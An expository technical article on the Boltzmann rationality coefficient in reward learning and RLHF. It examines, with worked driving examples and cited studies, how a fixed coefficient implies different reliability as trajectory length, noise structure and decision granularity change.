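# Horizon length and the meaning of the Boltzmann rationality coefficient

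## The Boltzmann model of choice and its coefficient

The Boltzmann model is a formula for how likely a person is to pick each option from a set when they do not always pick the best one. Psychologists and economists have used versions of it for decades to describe the choices of experimental subjects, shoppers and commuters. In artificial intelligence, it underlies much of reward learning, in which a system infers what people want from their choices instead of having a programmer write the objective down. Because people make mistakes, the system needs an assumption about how often and how badly they do so. The Boltzmann model expresses that assumption as a single number, the rationality coefficient β. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the model the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns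 to act so as to collect reward.

### Reward, return and horizon

Suppose a passenger has taken two ten-minute drives across town and has to say which was better. A minute-by-minute record of either drive is a trajectory, a sequence of states (the car's position, its speed, the traffic) and actions (braking, turning, changing lane). Each minute has a reward, a number for how much the passenger liked it, say 1 for smooth driving and 0 for stop-and-go. The number of steps, here ten, is the horizon, T, and the sum of the rewards is the return. If drive A had seven smooth minutes and drive B had six, the returns are 7 and 6, and A is better by 1. If the passenger sees only part of each drive, such as a three-minute clip, that part is a segment, and the sum of its rewards is a partial return.

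In reward learning, the system is not given these numbers. It observes that the passenger chose A and looks for rewards that would have made that choice likely. To do this, it needs a rule for how likely each choice is given the rewards.

### The formula

Write R(i) for the return of option i. The Boltzmann model sets the probability of choosing i at

P(i) = exp(β·R(i)) / [sum over all options j of exp(β·R(j))]

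The exponential is always positive, so even a terrible option keeps some small chance, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe β as modelling how rational the person is. With two options the formula shrinks to an S-shaped logistic curve in the difference between the returns:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R(A) − R(B))))

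Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use this version for people who compare two answers from a language model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure that turns such comparisons into a training signal.) Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B gives the odds. The two denominators cancel, which leaves exp(β·R(A)) / exp(β·R(B)), and taking the logarithm gives

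log-odds of A over B = β·(R(A) − R(B))

A log-odds of zero means the two options are equally likely, and each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For the two drives, whose returns differ by 1, three values of β give the following results.

| β | Log-odds | Odds of A over B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

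At β = 0, the returns have no influence on the choice. At β = 1, the passenger picks the worse drive about one time in four, and at β = 5, about one time in 150. As β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better drive approaches 1.

Two assumptions are enough to produce the exponential when there are at least three options. The first is that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their returns and rise with it. The second, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that adding or removing a third option doesn't change those odds. The odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, while the corresponding differences in return add. So the odds must be a function that turns sums into products, and the only increasing function that does this is exp(β·difference) for some positive β. Pitis sets out this argument, which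 goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, and points out that no set of axioms determines β. The argument fails with only two options, because any increasing function of the difference would satisfy the assumptions.

The independence assumption is also the easiest part of the model to criticize. In an example from Pitis, a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula treats all eleven as separate options and gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%, even though there are only two distinct answers. Economists have ways to fix this, such as nested models that first group similar options. The problem does not arise in a single comparison between two drives.

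### β and the scale of reward

An exponent has to be a pure number, so β has units of one over reward. In the example, β = 1 means 1 per smooth minute. If the same drives were scored in smooth seconds, a difference of 1 would become 60, and describing the same passenger would require β = 1/60. Likewise, doubling every reward and halving β changes none of the probabilities, because the two changes cancel inside the exponent.

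Choices alone therefore reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so a value of β doesn't show how careful someone was unless the rewards are also given. Pitis concludes that any claim about the "right" temperature (1/β, a term borrowed from physics along with the formula) is vacuous until someone fixes the reward scale. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) makes the same point about games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves exactly like a very irrational one with a lot at stake.

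The usual way to deal with this is to set β to 1, so that the scale of the rewards absorbs it. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, explains this convention for the economists' version of the formula, and warns that the scale still exists even though the data cannot identify it, and that it matters when the model is applied in a specific context. Reward-learning papers often adopt the convention without stating it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, list several well-known papers that leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, and several others that fix it at some value by rule of thumb. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still omits β, with only the summed reward in the exponent.

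Setting β = 1 does no harm if the system can scale the rewards it learns up or down, because a very consistent passenger simply comes out with larger rewards. But if something else fixes the scale, such as a cap on the size of rewards or a prior belief about how large they are likely to be, then β = 1 is a factual claim about the passenger that may be false. Bayesian methods face this risk because they start from a prior over rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrated behaviour require the designer to specify β, and that a wrong value can bias the learning signal or lose it. Estimating β itself requires choices that people made under an already known reward, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

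### β as the inverse of an error

The same formula can also be read as a model of noisy perception, which makes it easier to see what β might measure. Suppose the passenger has a definite value for each drive but perceives it with some error. Drive A feels like R(A) plus a random amount, drive B feels like R(B) plus another random amount, and the passenger names whichever feels better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right) with scale 1/β, the Boltzmann formula gives the exact probability of choosing each drive. Kaufmann and colleagues instead multiply the value by β and add an error of standard size. The two versions agree because multiplying everything by β does not change which drive feels better.

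A large β thus means small errors. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of each error as π²/6 divided by the square of the coefficient, so each error has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. The difference between the two errors in a comparison has a standard deviation of about 1.81/β. At β = 1, this standard deviation is larger than the true gap of 1 between the drives, so the errors often reverse the order. At β = 5, it is only 0.36, the gap is nearly three times as large, and the errors almost never reverse the order.

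*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts an argument from the 1960s for the Gumbel distribution. The argument starts from sensations made up of many small stimuli. If a sensation reflects the strongest of its stimuli, its distribution tends to the Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus. If it reflects their average, the distribution tends to the normal, which leads to an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar for pairwise comparisons. The shape of the error therefore matters little there, and much less than its spread.

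It is less clear whether the error is the chooser's or the analyst's. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the background text to that year's Nobel prize in economics, contrasts two interpretations. In the psychological interpretation, choice is itself random, so the same passenger might answer differently tomorrow. McFadden's economic approach treats each person's choice as deterministic and attributes the randomness to what the analyst does not know about the person and the options. Calling β a *rationality* coefficient assumes the psychological interpretation. But if the model's rewards cover only smoothness, a passenger who chose drive B because of the music on the radio will look noisy and get a low β without having made a mistake.

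Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann model without assuming perceptual errors. They imagine a person who settles for good enough, and whose choices fall short of the best available reward by at most ε on average. Of all the patterns of choice that meet this condition, the Boltzmann model has the maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes as little as possible beyond the condition itself. A larger ε gives a smaller β. Because ε is an amount of reward for the whole option, this derivation ties β to the reward scale, just as the error reading does.

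### Where the model came from

Several fields arrived at the formula separately. Hamilton and colleagues relate that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the version for pairs in 1928, to rate chess players, and that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Statisticians still call it the Bradley–Terry model. In his 1959 book, Luce supplied the axiom about irrelevant alternatives and extended the model from pairs to sets of any size.

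McFadden's work on travel brought the formula into economics as the multinomial logit model. In Access Magazine, McFadden recalls drawing on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to predict how individual commuters choose between car, bus and train. McFadden's team tested the model on BART, the Bay Area's new rail system, before it opened. Official planners expected BART to carry about 15% of work trips, while the team forecast 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus.

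Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning extended the model to whole trajectories. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed this version in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to model the routes drivers take, using data they describe as noisy and imperfect. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) restates the model: the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of the reward along it. Each option is therefore a sequence of steps whose value is a sum over those steps, whereas McFadden's commuter chose among a few modes of transport, each with a single value.

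Reward learning now applies the model to two main kinds of data. In comparisons, a person sees two trajectories or segments and picks one, and the formula for pairs applies directly. In demonstrations, the person performs the task, and the system treats the result as a choice from everything the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues showed that many other signals can be modelled as choices in the same way. For example, a person who switches a robot off is treated as choosing the switched-off trajectory over the one the robot was about to follow.

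Their definition covers trajectories of one fixed horizon. As long as the horizon stays fixed, we can set β to 1 by convention, because rescaling the rewards absorbs the coefficient. But the same passenger, with the same likes and dislikes, may judge three-minute clips one day and hour-long journeys the next. If the passenger's choices over clips and over journeys call for different values of β, no single rescaling can absorb both. The returns in the exponent are also sums, which can grow with every minute added to the drive. This raises the question of what one value of β measures about a person when the length of the behaviour changes.

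## Why a fixed coefficient implies more reliable choices over longer horizons

In the passenger's ten-minute drives, A had seven smooth minutes and B had six, so their returns differed by 1. If both drives instead last 100 minutes with the same proportions of smooth driving, the returns become 70 and 60, and the gap grows to 10. With β still at 1, the log-odds of choosing A rise from 1 to 10, and the chance that the passenger chooses the worse drive falls from about one in four to about one in 22,000. The passenger's tastes are the same, and A's advantage is still 0.1 per minute. The choice is more reliable only because the returns add up more minutes.

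### The log-odds grow in proportion to the horizon

For two trajectories of T steps each, write d for the per-step gap, the average difference in reward per step. The returns then differ by dT, and the formula for pairs becomes

log-odds of A over B = βdT

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βdT))

Because d is an average, these equations hold for any pattern of rewards over the steps. They imply that choices become more reliable as T increases whenever d stays roughly constant, for instance when one driver is steadily smoother than the other. The results for β = 1 and d = 0.1 are as follows.

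| Horizon T | Log-odds | Chooses the better option | Chooses the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

Each added step multiplies the odds of a correct choice by exp(βd), here about 1.105, so the odds grow exponentially with the horizon. The passenger does barely better than chance over one minute but is almost never wrong over 100 minutes. Because the odds depend on β and T only through their product, a passenger with β = 1 who judges 100-minute drives behaves exactly like one with β = 10 who judges ten-minute drives.

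*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states that doubling a simulated judge's temperature, 1/β, has the same effect as halving every difference in return. If the judge ranks a given pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers its accuracy on that pair to 75%. Doubling the length of both trajectories at a constant per-step gap doubles the difference in return, which raises accuracy from 75% to 90%. A second doubling raises it to 98.8%.

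The model also limits the passenger's average loss from mistakes. The average loss per comparison is the gap times the probability of a wrong choice, or dT / (1 + exp(βdT)). This loss peaks at about 0.28/β and then falls towards zero as the gap widens. With β = 1, the passenger loses at most 0.28 smooth minutes per choice on average, whether the drives last ten minutes or ten hours. That fits poorly with Jeon and colleagues' description of a person who settles for good enough, who would presumably give up more on a ten-hour drive than on a ten-minute one.

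### Fixed coefficients in simulated judges

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) says that nearly all recent work on learning from preferences between segments models preference as a logistic function of the difference in summed rewards. The paper mostly leaves out the temperature and lets the scale of the rewards absorb it, which is safe as long as every segment in the data has the same length.

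The effect is easiest to see with simulated judges. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for preference learning built around several simulated "teachers", each with a different flaw. One teacher chooses between segments by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to the rewards summed over each segment. Lee and colleagues found that the two learning algorithms they tested often performed poorly with this teacher. But its noise depends on the segment length and the size of the task's rewards as much as on β. If the segments were ten times as long, the same teacher would make far fewer mistakes wherever the reward gap per step stayed the same.

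*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) follows the B-Pref design. Its simulated judge labels two segments equal when their returns differ by less than a set fraction of the average segment return. This threshold grows with segment length because longer segments have larger average returns. However, β does not change with length, and the probability of a correct label still depends on β times the raw difference in return.

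A designer can also fix the reliability and derive the coefficient from it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales the reward until the average preference probability over its evaluation trajectories is 0.9. If every pair had the same per-step gap of 0.1, the rescaling would be equivalent to setting β = 2.2 for ten-step trajectories and β = 0.22 for 100-step ones. The simulated judge is then equally noisy at both lengths, although the 0.9 is a convention rather than a measurement of real judges.

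Some models add a rate of error that does not depend on the gap. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which the person follows the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. With two options, a random pick is right half the time, so accuracy can never exceed 95%. The passenger with β = 1 would then choose the better drive 70.8% of the time at ten minutes and 95% at 100 minutes. Reliability still rises with length, up to that limit.

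### What near-certain choices do to a learner

Near-certain choices are a problem for systems that learn from comparisons. A judge who picks A 99.995% of the time at a gap of 10 picks it even closer to 100% of the time at a gap of 20, and no realistic number of comparisons would distinguish the two gaps. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace a known weakness of RLHF methods to this flattening of the curve. For methods that gather comparisons during training, all earlier guarantees require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of the reward. Chen and colleagues' method needs a number that grows only polynomially with that range, in part because it periodically replaces the model that supplies the rival responses with a better one, which keeps the gaps small. They assign a single reward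 to each whole response, but if rewards between 0 and 1 per step add up over T steps, the range can be as large as T.

*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) sums per-step rewards between 0 and 1 over H steps, so the difference in total reward that enters the choice curve can range from −H to H. The paper's guarantee requires the curve's slope to be at least 1/κ over that range, and the guarantee weakens as κ grows. The slope of the logistic curve is only about exp(−H) at a difference of H, so κ has to be about 22,000 for a horizon of ten steps. The paper mistakenly gives κ = 2, which would require a slope of at least 1/2, but the logistic curve's slope never exceeds 1/4.

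Wrong choices also affect the inferred rewards more as trajectories get longer. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Because β multiplies the gap in return, the likelihood also falls exponentially as that gap grows with length. At β = 1 and d = 0.1, a single wrong choice between two 100-minute drives has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the passenger's true rewards, so a learner will strongly favour almost any other rewards that explain the choice. In the model with 10% random choices, the same mistake has a probability of about 1 in 20.

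### When the gap grows slowly or not at all

These results hold only if the per-step gap stays the same as trajectories lengthen. Suppose instead that the same driver makes both trips and drives smoothly seven minutes in ten on average. The difference in reward each minute is 1, 0 or −1, and it averages zero. If the minutes are independent, their variances of 0.42 add, so after T minutes the difference in return has a standard deviation of about 0.65√T. That is about 2 smooth minutes for ten-minute trips and about 20 for 1,000-minute trips. A horizon 100 times as long raises the typical log-odds only tenfold, because the typical gap per minute shrinks from about 0.2 to about 0.02.

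Most real pairs combine a steady difference with chance. If driver A is smooth with probability 0.7 in each minute and driver B with probability 0.6, A's expected lead after T minutes is 0.1T smooth minutes, and chance variation around it has a standard deviation of about 0.67√T. The standard deviation is larger than the expected lead until about 45 minutes. Log-odds measured on short clips may therefore grow roughly with √T, while those measured on whole journeys grow with T.

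When reward comes only at the end, the log-odds do not grow with the horizon. If a win at chess is worth 1 and a loss 0, the returns of a won and a lost game differ by 1 after 20 moves or after 200, so the log-odds of choosing the won game are β in both cases. A clip from the middle of a game contains no reward, so the model predicts even odds between any two such clips. Knox and colleagues point to games like this, and to tasks where the aim is to reach a goal as fast as possible. In those tasks each step typically has the same negative reward, so any two clips of equal length that stop short of the goal have equal returns.

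Knox and colleagues propose using regret in the exponent instead of summed reward, partly because people can often tell good play from bad before they know the result. Their model scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available, and it predicted people's preferences in a grid-world delivery task better than summed reward did. But regret is also summed over steps. A player who makes slightly suboptimal moves throughout accumulates regret in proportion to the length of the clip, so the log-odds grow with length, which they did not do in the chess example.

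Stretches shared by two routes don't affect the difference between their returns. If the routes differ only by a five-minute detour, adding an hour on the same motorway to both changes their returns equally and leaves the choice probabilities the same. Smits, Pel and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets*, consider this property of the economists' logit model unrealistic. A traveller presumably notices five minutes more readily on a ten-minute trip than on a two-hour one. If so, the Boltzmann model overstates reliability on the longer trip by predicting the same reliability for both.

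### Errors that grow with the trajectory

The detour example suggests that people perceive long trajectories less precisely than short ones. If β is read as the inverse of an error, β = 1 means that the error in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1.81 smooth minutes, whatever the length of the drives. Few people could judge 1,000-minute drives to within two minutes. If two such drives had 700 and 600 smooth minutes, the passenger would have to misjudge the gap by 100 minutes, or 55 standard deviations, to get the order wrong.

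To allow for this, let the standard deviation of the error in a comparison grow in proportion to T to the power a. This power is the noise exponent. The effective β is the inverse of the error, so it is proportional to T to the power −a. With a constant per-step gap, the difference in return grows in proportion to T, and the log-odds therefore grow in proportion to T to the power 1 − a. If they equal 1 at ten steps, then

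log-odds at horizon T = (T/10)^(1−a)

With a = 0, the error has a fixed size per judgement. This describes a passenger who keeps an exact count of smooth minutes and slips once, when naming a drive. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* includes such an error in its model of an experiment where people watched a sequence of tilted bars, presented as playing cards, and worked out which deck the cards came from. This error, called selection noise in the paper, affects only the response and is equivalent to a "softmax" rule, another name for the Boltzmann formula.

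With a = 1/2, the passenger misjudges each minute separately, rating some too high and others too low. If each minute adds an independent error with variance s², the total variance is s²T, and the standard deviation is s√T. The same card study assumes this kind of noise in weighing evidence, with n cards adding variance nσ². Independent errors partly cancel, so the error per minute shrinks as the drive gets longer. Longer drives are still easier to compare, but the advantage grows more slowly.

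With a = 1, the error is proportional to length. A passenger who overrates every minute of drive B by 0.05 is off by 0.5 after ten minutes and by 5 after 100. The error then grows as fast as the gap, so the extra minutes do not make the choice more reliable. The same thing happens if the passenger judges each drive's average smoothness with an error of fixed size, because the total is T times the average. Length normalization, which a later section covers, builds this kind of judgement into the model. Psychologists call the pattern Weber's law when it appears in estimates of quantity. *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?* (Testolin and McClelland, 2020) defines it as uncertainty that increases in proportion to the average estimate, and re-examines whether estimates of number follow it.

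Smits and colleagues illustrate the difference between a = 1/2 and a = 1 using travel times on a road. Suppose a driver expects a one-kilometre stretch to take one minute, with a standard deviation of 0.2 minutes. If a five-kilometre stretch is like five independent one-kilometre stretches (the additivity postulate), its standard deviation is about 0.45 minutes. If it is like one kilometre scaled up five times (the scaling postulate), its standard deviation is one minute.

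The next table applies the three exponents to a passenger who chooses the better drive 73.1% of the time at ten minutes, with a per-step gap of 0.1 throughout.

| Horizon T | Fixed error (a = 0) | Independent error at each step (a = 1/2) | Error proportional to length (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 57.8% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 90.3% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 99.995% | 95.9% | 73.1% |

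At 100 minutes, the effective β is 1 with fixed error, about 0.32 with independent error and 0.1 with proportional error. All the figures assume a logistic choice curve, but sums of many independent errors tend towards a normal distribution, which would give 97.4% instead of 95.9%. Below ten minutes the order of the columns reverses, so very short clips can also help distinguish the exponents. An exponent above 1 would mean reliability falls with length, as it might if the passenger grew tired or forgot the early part of the drive.

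The exponent is 1/2 only if the errors are strictly independent, and even a small shared component moves it towards 1. If the errors in any two minutes have a correlation ρ, the variance of their sum over T minutes is s²[T + T(T − 1)ρ]. With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation grows by a factor of 7.6 between ten and 100 minutes, compared with 3.2 for independent errors and 10 for proportional ones. The passenger's accuracy at 100 minutes is then 78.9%, much nearer to the 73.1% for proportional errors than to the 95.9% for independent ones.

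People tend to repeat errors in their actions. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who walks to work by route A four days running although route B is shorter. The Boltzmann model of trajectories treats each day's choice as independent, so it still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the Boltzmann formula to policies, which are rules for how to act in every situation, so a mistake made once is likely to recur. Their model predicted human behaviour in a two-player cooking game far more accurately than the usual version. This evidence concerns actions rather than judgements of finished drives, but a passenger with a lasting bias towards one driving style would make correlated errors in the same way. The model still multiplies a constant β by a sum of rewards, so it does not show how β should change with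 length.

Researchers can use the exponent to work out where in a judgement the error arises. In *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence*, Scott, Constantinople and colleagues (2015) had rats compare the number of light flashes on their left and right. If each flash added independent noise, the error would grow with the square root of the number of flashes. The rats' error grew linearly instead, which suggests that the noise enters after the brain has processed the individual flashes.

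However, an error at the final step does not necessarily mean that a = 0. *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes* models a person who accumulates a value for each of two past sequences, with noise at every observation, and then compares the totals by the logarithm of their ratio, again with noise. The ratio of 70 to 60 is the same as that of 7 to 6, so a fixed amount of noise in this final comparison makes choices equally reliable at 10 minutes and at 100, as an exponent of 1 would.

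### The assumption behind a constant β

A model that applies one β at every length assumes an exponent of 0, so the error stays the same size however long the drive is. The formula does not show this assumption because β is its only term for the size of the error. Smits and colleagues note that the logit model requires the errors of all routes in a choice set to be independent and to have equal variance. Using the same β for ten-minute and 100-minute drives also requires the variance to be equal across choices of different lengths. Luce's axioms constrain only the choices a person makes under one set of conditions, so they allow β to fall as T rises.

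Data from a single length cannot test the assumption, because a passenger with any of the three exponents fits the formula perfectly at that length. Data from two lengths cannot test it either unless the rewards are known. If the differences between drives are due to chance, the typical gap between them grows with √T. If the passenger also makes independent errors at each step, the total error grows with √T too, so reliability does not change. The choices would look just like those of a passenger whose errors grow in proportion to length and who chooses between drives with a constant per-step gap.

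The exponent makes a large difference when a system applies a β measured at one length to drives of another. Suppose a designer measures β = 1 on ten-minute drives, and the passenger's errors are proportional to length. In 100 comparisons between 100-minute drives, the passenger will choose the worse drive about 27 times. With β fixed at 1, the expected number is 0.005. If the system can't rescale the rewards, it has to attribute those choices to preferences the passenger doesn't have.

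## Demonstrations, where the number of alternatives also grows

In a comparison, the passenger chooses between two drives, however long they last, whereas a demonstration counts as a choice among all the trajectories the driver could have produced. Suppose the road has two lanes, the driver picks one each minute, and the better lane is worth 2 more per minute than the worse one. There are two possible one-minute drives, 1,024 ten-minute drives and about 10^15 fifty-minute drives. With A actions at each of T steps, there are A^T possible trajectories. The logarithm of this number, T·log A, is also the largest possible entropy of a trajectory when the outcome of every action is certain, as *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) proves. The returns in the Boltzmann formula grow with the horizon, but so does the number of alternatives to the best drive.

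### The trajectory model splits into single steps

Suppose the lane chosen in one minute has no effect on later minutes. The exponential of a sum of rewards is a product of exponentials, and the sum over all possible drives is also a product, with one factor per minute. The probability of a whole drive is therefore

P(drive) = P(lane in minute 1) × P(lane in minute 2) × … × P(lane in minute T)

where each factor is the ordinary Boltzmann formula for a choice between two lanes. With β = 1 and a gap of 2, the driver picks the better lane 88.1% of the time in every minute of a drive of any length. The chance of getting all 50 minutes right is 0.881 to the power 50, or about 0.175%. If a passenger with the same β compared this perfect drive with one spent entirely in the worse lane, the returns would differ by 100, and so would the log-odds.

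| Horizon T | Possible drives | Driver gets every step right | Log-odds of all-right over all-wrong in a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 28.1% | 20 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 0.175% | 100 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 0.0003% | 200 |

The perfect drive is still the most likely single drive. Any particular drive with one wrong minute is 7.4 times less likely, but there are 50 such drives, and together they are 6.8 times as likely as the perfect one. The most probable number of wrong minutes is six.

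The error reading of β also shows this. Suppose each possible drive has its own Gumbel error of scale 1/β, and the driver takes whichever drive seems best. The largest of N such errors typically exceeds a single one by log(N)/β, which is 0.69T/β with two lanes. The largest error therefore grows in proportion to length, even though the size of the error on any one drive doesn't change.

Alternatively, there could be a separate error for each lane in each minute. The driver would then pick whichever lane seemed better at the time, again with 88.1% accuracy. Both accounts give every demonstration exactly the same probability, so no number of lane demonstrations can show which one describes the person. But they give different probabilities for comparisons. For example, two 50-minute drives might use different lanes in 25 of the minutes, with A in the better lane for 13 of them and B for 12, so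 that A leads by 2. With one error per drive (a noise exponent of 0), the passenger picks A 88.1% of the time. With a separate error for each lane and minute (an exponent of 1/2), the standard deviation of the error in the comparison rises from 1.81 to 9.07, and the passenger picks A only about 59% of the time.

### Equal shortfall per step or equal shortfall in total

In the maximum-entropy derivation by Jeon and colleagues, β follows from ε, the shortfall in expected reward that a person tolerates. Maximizing the entropy, −Σ P(i)·log P(i), at a given shortfall requires log P(i) to equal a constant plus β·R(i), where β is the multiplier that enforces the constraint.

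Unless all options are equally good, raising β always raises the expected reward, so each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. A person who does worse than random choice has a negative β.

If the driver chose lanes at random, they would lose 1 per minute on average. At β = 1, the driver is in the worse lane 11.9% of the time and loses 2 for each minute there, so the average loss is 0.238 per minute, or 11.9 over 50 minutes.

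"Equally rational" can therefore mean two things when the horizon changes. If the driver tolerates a loss of 0.238 per minute, β stays at 1 for drives of every length. If the driver instead tolerates that loss over the whole drive, then on a 50-minute drive they can choose the wrong lane only about once in 420 minutes, which requires a β of about 3.0. The required β is 2.2 for ten minutes, 3.4 for 100 and 4.5 for 1,000, so it rises roughly with the logarithm of the horizon.

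In comparisons with a constant per-step gap, keeping accuracy the same on longer drives required β to fall as 1/T. A designer who wants a simulated person to be equally reliable over whole drives of any length would therefore have to raise β for demonstrations and lower it for comparisons as drives get longer. The maximum-entropy argument doesn't establish whether the total or the per-step shortfall stays constant in real people, though a constant per-step shortfall fits better with a person who falls further short on a longer drive.

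### How many decisions a demonstration contains

The per-step reading depends on what counts as a step. A designer could divide the same 50-minute drive into half-minute choices, each with a gap of 1, or into five-minute choices, each with a gap of 10. With β = 1, the log-odds of the all-right drive over the all-wrong one in a comparison would be 100 either way, but a demonstrator would be far more likely to get every choice right under the five-minute division.

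| Decisions in 50 minutes | Gap per decision | Each decision right | All decisions right | Expected total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 73.1% | Almost never | 26.9 |
| 50 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.175% | 11.9 |
| 25 | 4 | 98.2% | 63.5% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.95% | 0.005 |

The β that describes a demonstrator therefore depends on the length of a time step as well as the scale of the rewards. Designers often choose time steps to suit the simulator or the robot, and a person may make decisions far less often than once per step.

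Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people do not choose among all physically possible trajectories. Someone crossing a city picks from a few familiar options, such as walking or taking a taxi, and may never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle. A system that assumes the person considered every option could conclude that they like sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan instead apply the Boltzmann formula to a menu of single actions and longer routines. Their model predicted the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links from one Wikipedia article to another, considerably better than the standard model did.

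If people choose this way, the number of decisions depends on how many routines a task takes, and may grow much more slowly than the number of steps. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses two coefficients, one for how reliably a person picks a plan and one for how precisely the person carries it out. Two coefficients can describe a driver who is good at choosing roads but poor at keeping to the smoother lane, which a single β cannot do.

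### When early actions have lasting effects

In the lane example, a mistake costs 2 and is then over. Many actions also change what is possible later, so the model needs a number for their whole consequences. The optimal action value, written Q*, is the reward from an action plus the most the person could expect to collect afterwards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list Boltzmann choice over these values as one of three standard models of behaviour in the field:

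P(action) is proportional to exp(β·Q*(action))

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) uses it with a fixed β and no discounting for a person who is still learning the task.

Suppose the driver can join a motorway that has no exits before the destination and is worth 0.1 more per minute than the side streets. If this is the only chance to join and n minutes remain, the two action values differ by 0.1n. With β = 1, the driver makes the right choice 99.3% of the time with 50 minutes left, 73.1% with 10 minutes left and 52.5% with 1 minute left. Comparing two whole drives with the same difference in value gives the same probabilities, because the driver is in effect choosing between two ways to complete the rest of the journey.

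A fixed β thus predicts more reliable choices early in a task than late, but this prediction depends on how long an action's effects last. If the driver could join or leave the motorway every minute, a wrong choice would lose the driver only 0.1 before it could be corrected, and the accuracy would be 52.5% throughout. Discounting, covered in the next section, limits how large the gap can become.

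The pattern seems reasonable for people who think harder when more is at stake. It seems less reasonable where distant consequences are hard to foresee, since the error in judging an action should then grow with the time remaining. As with comparisons of longer drives, a learner also infers more from an early mistake, because the probability of taking the side streets is 0.7% with 50 minutes left and 27% with ten minutes left.

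Optimal action values also contain an inconsistency. They assume that the driver will act perfectly from the next step on, although the model says that the driver will keep making mistakes. *Soft* action values replace the best future value with an average that gives extra credit for having several good options:

soft value of a state = (1/β) × log[sum over actions of exp(β × soft action value)]

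As Skalse and Abate explain, this is equivalent to a person who maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus for varied choices, where the bonus has weight 1/β to match the formula above. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove for β = 1 that soft choices at each step reproduce the trajectory model exactly when each action has only one possible outcome. Each action has probability exp(Q − V), where Q is its soft action value and V is the soft value of the current state. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory cancels the intermediate state values and leaves the exponential of the return, divided by a constant. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives the same proof in a few lines.

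In the lane example, optimal and soft values predict the same choices because both lanes lead to the same future. Their predictions differ when one action leaves more good options open. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (Rahme and Adams, 2019) describes a small decision tree with three first moves. The first leads to two endings worth 1 each, the second to one ending worth 1, and the third to an ending worth 0. For very large β, a person who uses optimal values chooses the first two moves equally often, while a person who uses soft values chooses the first move two thirds of the time.

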